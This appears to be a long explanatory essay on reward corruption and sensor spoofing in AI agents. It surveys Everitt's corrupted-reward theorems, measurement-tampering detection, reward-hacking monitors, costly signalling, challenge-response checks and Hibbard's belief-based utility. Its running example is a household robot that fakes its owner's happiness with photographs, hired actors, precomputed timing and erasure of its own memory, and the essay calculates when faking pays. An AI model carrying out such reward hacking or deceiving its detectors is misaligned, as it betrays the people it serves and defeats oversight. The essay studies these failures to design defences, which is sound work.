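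"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first proves that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − *R*(*s*) and the corruption cancels the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way.

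Suppose that, over 100 steps in one world, the best behaviour earns 90 units of true reward and the worst earns 10. In the mirror world these figures swap, so the best available total is again 90. Whatever the agent does, its totals in the two worlds add up to 100, so if it does better in one, it does worse in the other. If it earns 50 in each, it falls 40 short of the best total in both. No agent can guarantee a smaller shortfall than this, which is half the largest possible shortfall of 80. For the house robot, the shower's reward may be false and the reward for baking cakes real, or the other way round.

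Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail badly even when only a few states have corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct cases where ten states might be corrupt, two actually are, and the agent loses 0.9 units of true reward per step in the long run. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do equally badly. Both kinds of agent learn a state's reward only while they are in that state, so they never get evidence from other states that contradicts a corrupt reward.

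With *decoupled* feedback, an agent in one state can also learn about the rewards of other states. The robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose reports may be corrupt in at most *q* states. One theorem shows that the agent can then recover every true reward if, for each state, it can get a report from a state known to be safe or reports from more than 2*q* states. In the second case, at most *q* reports are wrong and more than *q* are right, so the majority is correct.

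Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states, of which at most one is corrupt. From both states, the agent receives the report that the first has reward 0 and the second has reward 1. The report must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. Without decoupled feedback, the agent sees only a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second, and three different pairs of true rewards remain possible. If the two full reports had disagreed, the agent couldn't have told which was right. A third report would show which one was, which is why the general condition requires more than 2*q* reports.

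The theorem guarantees success in a finite time, but its proof relies on the agent wandering at random and gives a very large upper limit on that time. For a world with ten states and four actions, where getting from any state to any other takes at most five steps on average, the limit is about 21 billion steps, though a sensible agent should need far fewer.

The limit on *q* is a more serious restriction. It suits a fault that stays in one place, such as the shower, but a photograph taped to the robot's lens travels with the robot. If the state of the world includes whether the photograph is there, then every ordinary state has a corrupt counterpart that differs only in having the photograph. Half of all states are then corrupt, so the number of reports can never exceed 2*q*. Only a state known to be safe would help, such as a laboratory where engineers inspect the lens before asking any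 questions.

Everitt and colleagues think learning from stories, or from occasional careful human evaluations, could fairly realistically meet their condition. They are less hopeful about learning by watching a person act, because it mostly gives information about states close to the current one. They recommend combining sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, other people's behaviour, stories and their parents' judgements.

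Everitt and colleagues also suggest a fallback for agents that can't cross-check. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among the states with high observed reward instead of always choosing the highest. In a small simulated grid with one corrupt tile, an ordinary learner averaged 0.92 observed reward but only 0.01 true reward, while quantilising agents averaged 0.67 to 0.77 true reward. This works if corrupt states are rare among those with high observed reward. A robot that has found a hundred good pictures and one way to cheer up its owner would nearly always pick a picture.

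### Correcting a false reading and detecting one

Control engineers have found the same "more than 2*q*" condition for physical sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider systems such as power grids and water networks, where an attacker may control some of the sensors. The state *x* changes according to a known matrix *A*, and the sensors' readings *y* depend on the state through a known matrix *C*:

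*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C* *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

The attacker chooses *e*(*t*), which can be any size but is zero for every sensor the attacker doesn't control. With up to *q* attacked sensors, an operator can always work out the true state only if any two different starting states would produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors at some point.

To see why, suppose that two states differ on exactly 2*q* sensors. If the attacker falsifies half of these sensors in the first state to match the second, and the other half in the second state to match the first, the operator receives identical data in both cases. So nobody can correct an attack on half the sensors or more. The operator can correct at most one false sensor out of three, two out of five, and three out of seven. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems of this kind reach this limit, given enough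 readings. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data can take an impractical amount of computing, so they also offer a faster method with a stricter condition.

Detecting an attack is easier than correcting it. *Linear system security* (2017) gives an example with seven sensors in which an attacker must control at least five to go undetected, but may need only three to make correction impossible. This favours setting the reward to the minimum across the channels, because a reward program can withhold reward when the channels disagree without identifying which one is wrong. However, one broken microphone can then stop all reward until somebody repairs it.

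Both the reward theorem and the sensor theorem assume a limit on the amount of corruption. The sensor theorem also needs exact equations for how the state changes, and nobody has such equations for a person's mood.

### One action that fools every channel

The usual argument for adding channels multiplies probabilities. If a trick fools each of three channels with probability 0.1, and the channels fail independently, it fools all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Now suppose that the robot also has a single action that controls all three channels at once with probability 0.05. The chance that they all fail becomes

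0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

which is 51 times higher. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. Adding a fourth channel that the same action also controls would lower the total only to about 0.050. Halving the chance that the shared action works would lower it to about 0.026, so it is better to spend effort on removing what the channels have in common.

Even 0.051 is too low for an agent that is trying to cause the failure, because it is the probability for one attempt and the agent can think of others. If the robot has twenty different ideas for controlling all the channels, each with an independent 0.05 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64 percent. Once the robot finds one that works, it can use it every day.

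The minimum rule still gives good protection against a robot that learns only by trial and error. Fooling one or two of the three channels earns nothing extra, whereas adding the scores would reward each step toward fooling all three. But a robot with a world model can work out the whole plan before trying any of it, and the minimum rule then gives it a reason to ignore partial tricks and look for one that fools every channel.

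A staged scene is such a trick. The robot could pay an actor to put on the wristband, sit at the kitchen table and laugh while the owner lies upstairs, still miserable. The camera records a real smile, the microphone real laughter and the wristband a lively pulse. In the notation of Fawzi and colleagues, *e*(*t*) is zero for every sensor, because the robot has changed the state of the kitchen and left the readings accurate. A heat sensor and a pressure pad in the chair would agree with the other sensors, because the actor also has body heat and weight.

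A channel could expose the actor only if it were connected to the owner in some other way. For example, the reward program could wait for a phone call from the owner's sister the next day. The gut's check on taste has some of this advantage because it happens later and further along the digestive tract. The robot can try to fake the phone call too, but then it has to keep two deceptions consistent.

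### Pooling the sensors of several machines

A single fake can still fool different kinds of sensor. A self-driving car may carry a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A picture of a pedestrian might fool the camera, but the lidar would measure a flat surface. A solid dummy in the road would fool both.

Machines can also check their sensors against each other's. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) describes a method for networks of machines that share what they detect. The method estimates how much to trust each machine and each object it reports. In the paper's case studies, an attacker took over one or two machines and made them report objects that weren't there. The method detected the false objects and did no harm when there was no attack.

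This kind of trust can adapt as evidence comes in, whereas a fixed vote treats every channel alike. But it depends on honest members whose observations contradict the false ones. If a dummy stands in the road, every passing vehicle will report it accurately and be trusted more as a result.

### Training a program to recognise complete fakes

The channels' final readings can't expose a trick that satisfies every channel, but a program that also has a record of what the agent did might. To test this, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four collections of text examples. Each example describes some actions and comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether they had the intended result. An example whose measurements are all positive is a "real positive" if the actions had that result and a "fake positive" if they didn't.

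One collection consists of short computer programs about a diamond in a vault. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in a description of the vault. In one fake positive, a robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, while other lines of code force the shine and description checks to pass. Another collection has stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit. An auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and examines the transactions, and in some stories the AI forges the evidence.

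The detector has to learn without labelled fakes. It gets a set of simple examples where the measurements are always right, and a larger set where some may be wrong, but nobody has marked which. If an AI tampers with only one of two cameras watching a vault, the recordings will contradict each other. Roger and colleagues hoped to learn from such failed attempts, so they trained a classifier to recognise cases where the measurements disagree. They then tested whether it also gave worse scores to fakes in which all the measurements agree. The classifier uses the internal activity of a language model that has learned to predict the measurements, rather than the text itself.

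This method did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect. On the diamond programs, it was among four methods that beat the simple alternatives. It also helped somewhat with a third collection, an artificial puzzle about rules for editing text. No method beat the simplest ones on the fourth collection, in which the measurements are software tests and a fake positive is a faulty program that passes them all. Roger and colleagues point out that a failed attempt at faking leaves no strong evidence in the last two collections. For example, a program that passes three of five tests is usually just a bad program.

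The examples were also fixed in advance, so no agent was trying to get past the detector. Roger and colleagues expect that a trained agent would produce very few partial fakes, since contradictory measurements would lower its reward. The detector would then have few examples to learn from when the fakes were most convincing. They suggest that people could write partial fakes by hand, or that developers could train a copy of the model to tamper somewhere it can do little harm.

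### Whether important tasks have enough measurements

A reader who reviewed *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the post that accompanied the paper, objects that nobody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people will want AI to do. Roger and colleagues are more optimistic. In their example of an AI that runs a power plant, an operator can check in several ways whether the plant is generating electricity or the AI is secretly buying it from elsewhere. They accept that the approach works badly for research whose value people can recognise only once it is finished. The household robot probably falls in between, since an owner's mood shows in many ways but none is as definite as an electric current.

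*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later piece by the same authors, treats the problem as part of a broader one and connects it to work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for unusual activity inside a model without assuming several measurements. They trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned a name from another. Their detectors learned from correct answers to easy questions, then had to detect when the model was following the faulty rule on harder ones. Detectors that also trained on the harder questions, without being told which answers were faulty, did best. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random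 faulty case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best average was 0.94 for one model but only 0.79 for the other, and no detector worked on every task. In most tasks, detection was harder with many names than with the original two, apparently because the detectors had been recognising the names themselves.

More recent work tests monitors that read a record of everything an agent did, which adds a channel based on its actions as well as their results. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 labelled records from 21 models working on software and research tasks. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares six language models as detectors of *reward hacking*, a broad term for earning reward in unintended ways. On the ranking measure that Johnston and colleagues used, the top three scored about 0.96. The stronger monitors caught nearly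 all tampering with the reward itself but did worst on a small group of cases where the agent exploited its environment. The weakest monitor, GPT-5 Nano, raised false alarms on 35 percent of the acceptable records. If every channel had to approve, an agent with that monitor would lose its reward for about a third of its honest work.

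## Cues that are costly or hard to fake

Extra sensors and monitors give an agent more tests to pass. Designers could also look for a single cue that would take more effort or resources to fake than the reward is worth. Economists and biologists have studied such cues since the 1970s because employers and peahens, much like reward detectors, have to use signs that somebody else can manipulate to judge something they can't observe.

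### When a false signal doesn't pay

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Spence calls observable traits that applicants can't control, such as age, *indices*, and those they can change at a cost, such as education, *signals*.

In his example, half-skilled and skilled workers are worth 1 and 2 to the employer, and education makes neither group more productive. Reaching level *y* costs the first group *y* and the second only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y*\* with it, and so won't bother if *y*\* is more than 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − *y*\*/2 from education, which beats 1 if *y*\* is less than 2. Education therefore separates the groups whenever

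1 < *y*\* < 2

If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each productive worker another 0.4 without giving the employer any more information.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi reached a similar idea while trying to explain the peacock's tail. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how it developed. In 1975 Zahavi proposed that such displays are reliable because they are a handicap, which only a fit male can survive. He later gave a different condition, that a false signal must cost its sender more than the sender could gain from it:

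cost of a false signal > gain from a false signal

In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which signals stay honest because each increase in display harms a weak male more than a strong one.

Penn and Számadó argue that the cost of cheating keeps a signal honest, and that an honest animal's own cost may be very low. They therefore call it a mistake to conclude, as many biologists did, that honest signals have to be costly. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, showed that in a broad class of models the honest sender's cost can take any value. If the cost is negative, the signal would be worth sending even if nobody responded.

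*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment with 196 students in Budapest, in which signals were more honest when the "high" symbol cost low-quality players more than high-quality ones. The researchers secretly assigned some players high quality and others low. These players sent one of two symbols to a receiver, who decided whether to give them a prize of 1,200 forints. In one version, choosing the "high" symbol cost low-quality players 1,500 forints extra and high-quality players only 200, so low-quality players could never gain by faking. About 71 percent of signals were honest in that version, compared with 49 percent when both symbols cost the same and 56 percent when the "high" symbol cost everyone 1,500 extra. It made no significant difference whether honest high-quality players paid for their symbol, got it free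 or earned money by using it. Even in the best version, receivers made the right decision only 58 percent of the time.

The most useful cue would be one that the real state produces without using extra resources. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* simulates this with microbes that respond to a shared signal. Cooperators produce a baseline amount of the signal without using extra resources, while liars have to spend resources to make it. Liars survived only where signalling and responding both took very few resources, and they were rare even there.

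### An agent that signals to itself

In all these cases one party sends the signal and another decides whether to believe it. A spoofing agent produces the cue and also collects the reward. There is no weaker type of robot for whom faking costs more, only one robot choosing between two plans. Let *d*(real) and *d*(fake) be the detector's scores for a real cue and a fake one, and let *c*(real) and *c*(fake) be what each costs the agent, in the same units. The agent does better by faking when

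*d*(fake) − *c*(fake) > *d*(real) − *c*(real)

Suppose a household robot's reward detector scores a real smile at 8 and a fake one at 10, since an artificial cue can outdo a natural one. Earning the real smile by cooking dinner takes 3 units of effort, and faking one with a photograph takes 6. Subtracting effort from score leaves 5 for the real smile and 4 for the fake, so the robot cooks dinner. If practice cuts the effort of faking to 2, the fake is worth 8 and the robot uses the photograph. Faking becomes the better choice once it takes less than 5 units of effort.

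Adding the same cost to both plans doesn't help. If the program demanded ten minutes of continuous smiling, and this added 2 to each cost, the robot would get 3 for honesty and 2 for the original fake, so it would make the same choice. Lowering the cost of honest work helps as much as raising the cost of faking. For example, if a happy owner keeps the robot charged and repaired, *c*(real) might fall from 3 to −1. Honesty would then be worth 9, which beats even the fake that costs 2.

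The balance can also shift from one evening to the next. After a death in the family, when the owner most needs the robot's help, cheering the owner up might use up 7 and leave only 1. The robot would then prefer the fake, even though it is hard to produce.

An agent may be able to reuse a fake that was hard to make. Suppose making a convincing film takes 60 points off a robot's score, and each showing takes off 2 and adds 10. Each showing then nets 8 points, 3 more than an honest evening, so the robot makes up the initial 60 after 20 evenings. A robot that cares only about the coming week would not make the film, but one that looks a year ahead would.

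It isn't obvious what a machine loses by carrying out either plan. A peacock's tail takes food to grow and puts the bird in danger, whereas a robot may not mind effort at all. Time and electricity matter to it only if using them up means less reward later. A very capable agent might need almost none of either, and the comparison would then depend only on the scores, 10 against 8. The resources needed to fake a cue can protect a detector from a moderately skilled agent, but against a highly skilled one the detector has to score the real thing at least as high as the best fake.

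Spence's employer has another advantage over a fixed detector, because it finds out how productive people are after hiring them and changes the wage offer.

### Smiling with the eyes

Most people can fake a *Duchenne smile*, as Jarrett (2012) reports in *Most people can fake a genuine "Duchenne" smile*. Any smile pulls up the corners of the mouth. A Duchenne smile, named after a French physician, also tightens the muscle around the eyes, which lifts the cheeks and produces crow's feet. Psychologists long thought that this muscle was outside voluntary control, which would have made the crow's feet an index in Spence's sense. Their mistake illustrates why Penn and Számadó advise calling such a trait a "putative" index until somebody has shown that a physical constraint prevents cheating.

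The psychologist Eva Krumhuber told 32 students in Cardiff that she would record them, then filmed them with a camera hidden in a bookshelf. They first watched jokes and funny clips. Then they looked at dull pictures and tried to smile as if amused, with a £10 prize for the most convincing performance. Among the 384 smiles, the eye muscle was active in 70 percent of the spontaneous ones and 83 percent of the posed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The students weren't enjoying the dull pictures when they posed Duchenne smiles, which use the eye muscle. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their positive feelings at 1.9 during these smiles and 3.7 during spontaneous Duchenne smiles.

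Sarah Gunnery and colleagues later asked 96 students to copy a Duchenne smile from a photograph, and 71 percent managed it. Jarrett points out that nobody in that study was unhappy, so it doesn't show how well an unhappy person could copy the smile. But *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles* cites earlier work in which people produced Duchenne smiles in unpleasant circumstances.

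The crow's feet in a Duchenne smile may mostly show how hard someone is smiling. In Krumhuber's research, posed Duchenne smiles were more intense than spontaneous ones. Jeffrey Girard's research, described in Spice's *Carnegie Mellon study questions influential Duchenne smile hypothesis*, also found that crow's feet seem to follow the intensity of a smile and don't show whether the person is happy. They still carry some information, since several studies found Duchenne smiles more often when people were enjoying themselves.

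Viewers can partly tell posed smiles from spontaneous ones. Krumhuber showed 30 of her clips to 52 other students, who rated how genuine each smile was. Spontaneous Duchenne smiles averaged 4.8 out of 7 when the smiler had felt strong emotion and 4.4 when the emotion was moderate. Posed Duchenne smiles averaged 3.7, hardly more than posed smiles without the eye marker. But when the same students rated how amused each person was, posed Duchenne smiles scored 3.8, the same as spontaneous ones with moderate emotion. A smile detector trained on the amusement ratings would therefore confuse these two kinds of smile, a mistake that training on the genuineness ratings would largely avoid.

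Movement helps viewers recognize a genuine smile more than the eyes do. Krumhuber and Manstead (2009), in *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?*, report that viewers found it harder to tell genuine smiles from posed ones in still pictures. Asymmetry, how long a smile stayed at its peak and traces of other expressions predicted viewers' ratings better than the eye marker did. Even so, *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* reports that people are right about 55 percent of the time in some studies and closer to 70 percent in others.

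An actor hired by the robot could also get the timing of a smile right without faking it. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* notes that people can smile spontaneously at a memory, so the actor could think of an old joke. Every muscle would then move as it does in a real smile, even though the owner was still miserable.

The robot doesn't need an actor to produce a Duchenne smile, because a program can draw one. The smile is difficult for people because of the nerves and muscles of the human face, which don't limit the program. It can draw crow's feet as easily as lips.

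### Blushes, pupils and returned glances

Other bodily signs, such as blushing and pupil widening, are beyond people's direct voluntary control. But a robot could still cause them in its owner by changing the room. Faces redden in the heat, so a robot whose detector treats flushed cheeks as a sign of pleasure could turn up the heating. Pupils widen in the dark, so it could also turn down the lights.

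A better program could measure the brightness of the room and allow for it, but dilated pupils alone still wouldn't show that a person is delighted. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* mentions pupil dilation as a readout of arousal that follows changes lasting about a second, and arousal rises with fear as well as delight. If the robot jumped out from behind a door, the person's pupils could dilate from real arousal caused by fear.

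Eye contact is more promising because it depends on what both parties are doing. Byrnes suspects that the human brainstem has a detector for when a person receives it. You can hear someone's voice or see them walk past without their knowing that you exist, but a person who meets your eyes is almost certainly thinking about you at that moment. He expects much the same of a person who turns to face you in sunglasses, or walks up and says "hey". In his theory, people come to want others' admiration partly because their brains register how others feel at just these moments.

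A detector that checks only the direction of the eyes is easy to fool, since a portrait of someone looking at the painter seems to look at everyone who stands in front of it. A stricter detector could also check whether the eyes respond to the robot, meeting its gaze when it comes in and looking away when it turns to the stove. A portrait can't do this, and an ordinary film won't do it at the right times.

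But the robot chooses when to come in and when to turn to the stove. It could play a film of someone looking up and then looking away, and time its own movements to match. The glances would then look like responses to the robot's movements. A test of timing is therefore much stronger if the timing depends on something the agent can't predict.

### Challenges that the agent can't foresee

Engineers call this idea *challenge and response* when they use it to protect sensors from outside attackers. It suits *active* sensors such as radar, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. Suppose a distance sensor has a 50% chance of sending a pulse each millisecond. A real wall returns an echo only when there was a pulse. A device that plays back fake echoes has to guess when to send them, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

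*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) describes a method of this type called PyCRA, which stimulates the surroundings at random and checks whether the sensor's readings respond as they should. The paper's case studies cover detecting attacks on magnetic encoders, keeping those encoders working during an attack, and detecting eavesdropping on RFID tags, the chips in items such as door passes.

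*NoiSense* (2017) describes a separate device, the challenger, that sits between the sensor and the thing it measures and briefly transmits a signal that alters the reading. A program then checks the data for the characteristic noise of both the sensor and the challenger. An old recording fails this check because it lacks the effect of the new signal. An attacker watching the data can see that they have changed but needs time to learn the challenger's pattern. The protection depends on the attacker lacking that time, and an agent that can practise on its own sensor every day has plenty of it.

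The PyCRA paper recommends the approach for systems "where inputs are mapped to outputs by well-understood models". A wall fits that description because physics determines its echo, but an owner's mood does not. The reward program could play a joke at a random moment and listen for laughter, but a happy person who has heard the joke before may stay silent, and a miserable one may laugh out of politeness.

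*Liveness checks* apply the same principle to people. An app that has to confirm someone's identity may ask them to turn their head or read out random digits, which a photograph can't do. The household robot's reward program could do the same before it accepted a smile. The fixed program would have to choose the digits itself and keep them from the rest of the robot until the last moment. The check would also have to be quick, because the robot could otherwise pass the digits to its actor, who would read them out with a smile. Passing the check shows only that something present can respond, not who is responding or how that person feels.

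### What a signed image proves

A camera can also protect its pictures with cryptography. The maker puts a secret number, the *private key*, in a chip inside the camera. When the camera takes a picture, the chip computes a short summary of the image data and combines it with the key to produce a *signature*. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature fits the picture. Changing a single pixel changes the summary, so the signature no longer fits.

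Having the camera sign each image with a key the robot doesn't have is good protection against a robot that feeds a picture straight into its reward program. The program would reject any image without a valid signature. The robot might still save a signed picture of a smile and send it again later, since the old signature is still valid. To prevent that, the program can send the camera a new random number each time and require the camera to sign it along with the image.

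None of this helps against the original photograph. The robot holds it in front of the lens, and the camera records it, signs the image and sends it on. In the notation used earlier, *x* = *O*(*s*, *a*), and the signature guarantees that the detector receives the *x* that the camera recorded. Holding up the photograph changes what the camera records, so the signature is still valid. It proves only which device took the picture and that nobody has altered it since.

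Signed cameras make some fakes harder to produce. A robot that could have sent a fake image file must instead show the camera a print of the image, or display it on a screen sharp enough to pass for a real scene. If the camera also measured depth, the robot would have to build a solid object. This raises *c*(fake), though probably only modestly for a robot with hands.

### How long a high price lasts

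Most of these defences depend on a fake being hard to make when engineers install the detector, but it can become easier as the agent gains abilities. For example, a check might require the owner to say six random digits. A robot that can only play complete recordings needs a million of them, one for each possible sequence. If it learns to join clips together, it needs ten, one for each digit. If it can generate speech and video of its owner, it needs only a short sample, even if the check requires twelve digits.

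By 2026, widely available programs can generate lifelike faces, copy a voice from a brief recording and make video with sound from a written description. Around 2000, a person would have needed a film studio to make the same clips. So a convincing face or voice, on its own, no longer takes much money or effort to fake.

A rough calculation shows how little a high starting price can buy. Let *c*₀ be the cost of a fake today and *c*\* the cost at which faking starts to pay. If the cost falls by a factor of *k* each year, the detector is safe for

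*T* = ln(*c*₀/*c*\*) / ln *k*

years. In the robot's case *c*\* was 5. A fake that costs 5,000 today looks hopelessly extravagant, but if its cost halves every year it becomes worthwhile after about ten years. If the cost falls to a tenth each year, this takes three. Making the cue another thousand times harder to fake would add only three more years at that faster rate.

The formula doesn't account for honest work getting easier, which would lower *c*\* and lengthen *T*. Some honest work does get easier, but I wouldn't expect it to do so in step with faking. Better video software, for example, makes smiles easier to fake without making a grieving owner easier to comfort.

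Engineers who track how hard each cue is to fake can replace a detector before its cue becomes too easy to fake. They have to do so before the agent finds the new method, which it may invent itself.

### Cues that only the target state produces

A few cues are hard to fake because the agent can only produce them by doing the task being rewarded. Suppose an agent gets reward for finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. The detector multiplies the numbers it receives and checks the result, so 89 and 97 pass. Any pair that passes is a real solution, so the agent has no way to fake one. The agent could still attack the program itself rather than faking its input, but that would be wireheading.

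This works because the input contains the whole target state. Proofs that a computer can check have the same property, provided the statement is the one people wanted proved. No picture or recording contains an owner's happiness, so the detector has to infer it from its effects.

Some effects are closer to the target than others, but MDG, a molecule that resembles glucose, can pass even the gut's test for glucose. By Penn and Számadó's standard, that test was therefore only another putative index, a cue assumed to be impossible to fake.

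For the household robot, the best available cue may be a long record of ordinary life. An owner who is doing well sleeps, sees friends, goes to work and keeps asking the robot for dinner. Like the signal from the cooperating microbes, these signs need no extra effort when the target state is real. To fake a year of them, the robot would have to deceive the friends and the employer too, or maintain a stand-in who was living a fairly good life, and that might take more effort than looking after the owner.

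The drawback is that, as with thirst, the reward would come too late to show which actions had earned it. If the engineers give the robot a quick estimate of how the year will turn out, based on this evening's smile, the robot can once again use the photograph to fake the smile.

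## Computing reward from the agent's beliefs or thoughts

A robot that has hung a photograph in front of its camera still believes, correctly, that its owner is miserable, but the reward program never receives that belief. An engineer could connect the program to the robot's world model instead of the camera, so that the reward depends on the probability the robot assigns to its owner being happy.

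Unlike a fixed detector, a reward computed from the robot's beliefs should become more accurate as the robot learns.

### Hibbard's model-based utility

Bill Hibbard, who had earlier wanted to reward machines for human happiness, developed a version of this idea in 2012. His agent infers a model of its environment from everything it has observed and done. It then uses that model to compute its *utility*, a number between 0 and 1 that replaces reward.

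Hibbard got the idea of computing reward from an agent's beliefs from his own motives. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He cares about the dogs' happiness and judges it by this mental picture, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the picture false.

In symbols, let *h* be the history of the agent's observations and actions, and let *z* be one possible course of the hidden events behind them. The utility is

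*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*) *u*(*h*, *z*)

where the sum runs over every possible *z*. If the household robot cares only about whether its owner is happy, this reduces to the robot's credence, given *h*, that the owner is happy.

Suppose the owner has had a bad day and this credence is 0.1. Happy owners smile at the camera 80 percent of the time and miserable ones 10 percent. If the camera has a clear view and records a smile, the credence rises to

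0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

If the robot has hung the photograph in front of the lens, the camera records a smile whatever the owner's mood. Both percentages become 100, and the credence is

0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

The robot's history includes its own actions, so it takes the photograph into account and gains nothing from the smile.

Looking through a clear lens doesn't raise the expected reward either. The camera has a 0.17 chance of recording a smile, which would raise the credence to 0.47, and a 0.83 chance of recording none, which would lower it to about 0.02. The expected credence is still 0.1. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect to raise its credence just by arranging what it sees, so to expect more reward, it has to do something for the owner.

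Hibbard's own example is an artificial world with three yes-or-no variables that normally cycle through seven patterns. At each step, one variable has a 1 percent chance of taking the wrong value, which disrupts the cycle. The agent can observe two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it sets a switch to match the third. It can also set its own observations to whatever it likes, as with the delusion box.

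With its real observations, the agent can match the third variable every time, because that variable always takes the value that one of the visible ones had a step earlier. If the agent replaces its observations, it has to calculate the value from memory, and it can't see when an error has occurred. It would be right only about 72 percent of the time after 70 unseen steps and little more than half the time after several hundred, so it leaves its observations alone.

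This agent has a reason to keep watching because its score depends on knowing the answer. Hibbard points out that in a perfectly predictable world, it would lose that reason once it had learned an accurate model. The household robot would get no direct reward for knowledge, so it would want a clear lens only because knowing the owner's mood helps it decide what to do. Hibbard offers examples but no general proof, a limitation Everitt and colleagues also note.

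### Why fake diamonds stop paying

Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies for faked inputs. The reward can be *history-based*, depending on everything the agent has observed and done, or *belief-based*, depending on the agent's estimate of the state of the world.

The grid with one real diamond shows how both methods would work. Under the original reward, the agent gets 4 for making four fake diamonds appear and 1 for moving the real one to the goal area. A history-based reward function can count the agent's visits to the tampering square and subtract the fakes, which leaves 4 − 4 = 0. A belief-based reward is also 0, without a special rule for subtraction, because the agent's world model shows that the real diamond hasn't moved and the goal area is empty. Moving the real diamond to the goal area still gets a reward of 1 under either method, so it is now the better plan.

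The causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use provide a more general reason. If something can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. With a belief-based reward and correct updating, observations can raise the expected reward only by helping the agent choose where to push. So the agent has no reason to cover its lens with diamonds, and may have a reason to clean it.

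A history-based reward suits the grid because its designers know which squares tamper with the view. In a house, designers would have to work out in advance what every possible record of sights, sounds and movements implies about the owner's mood. With a belief-based reward, the learned model makes those inferences instead.

A belief-based reward can still be wrong while the agent's model is poor. On its first visit to the tampering square, an agent may believe the diamond it sees is real and be rewarded for it. If its value function learns from that reward, the agent may start to favor the square. Once the agent notices that these diamonds follow it around, it stops believing they are real and the reward stops. The reward is therefore least reliable early on, when the agent is also least able to plan a trick.

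### Finding happiness in a learned model

To use such a reward, the designer has to find the target state inside a model that didn't exist when they wrote the reward program. Hibbard distinguishes environments by how much the designer knows about them. In chess, the designer can write the whole model in advance and define the reward in terms of the board. In an unknown environment, the designer has nothing for the reward to refer to. The physical world falls in between, so Hibbard would give the agent a *specification*, such as a description or pictures, and have a program match it to a structure in the learned model.

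Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The program would have to find the part of the model that represents John Smith, and then the part that represents his health. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching programs exist and leaves out the details. In his artificial world, the specification is "the variable that the agent doesn't observe", which identifies a variable only because there is exactly one that the agent doesn't observe.

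Faked smiles can cause trouble again when the engineers choose which part of the world model to reward. Suppose they specify happiness with a thousand pictures of smiling people, and the matching program picks the part that responds most strongly to them. That part might represent happiness, smiles, or pictures of smiles. If it represents pictures of smiles, the robot gets its reward for believing that a picture of a smiling face is in front of it, and it can make that belief true by holding up a photograph.

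The engineers could improve the examples by including happy people who aren't smiling and miserable people standing next to cheerful portraits. But as in Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard over smiley faces, examples rule out only the alternatives that somebody thought to test.

Hibbard expects agents in the real world to keep learning, and he notes that the structures matching a specification may then change. The agent's model can also be wrong. In his artificial world, the rare errors might coincide with the agent's use of its switch, and the agent would then wrongly conclude that the switch caused them. Similarly, a robot that happened to sing on its owner's good days could come to believe that its singing cheers people up. It would then get a reward for singing until it saw enough evidence to the contrary.

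### Corrupting one's own beliefs

The argument also assumes that the agent does not corrupt its own beliefs. Suppose the robot arranges for a friend to put a film of the smiling owner in front of the camera and then erase the robot's memory of the arrangement. The next morning, the robot sees smiles all day and becomes 95 percent sure that the owner is happy. This *belief tampering* is still spoofing as defined here, because the detector's cue is now the belief, and the robot has produced that belief without the target state.

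Whether the robot would do this depends on how it scores the plan. The plan scores 0.95 if the robot predicts the reward it will receive tomorrow, but only 0.1 if it uses its present beliefs to predict how the owner will actually be. The earlier calculation, in which arranging the evidence gained nothing, assumed that the robot would remember what it had done.

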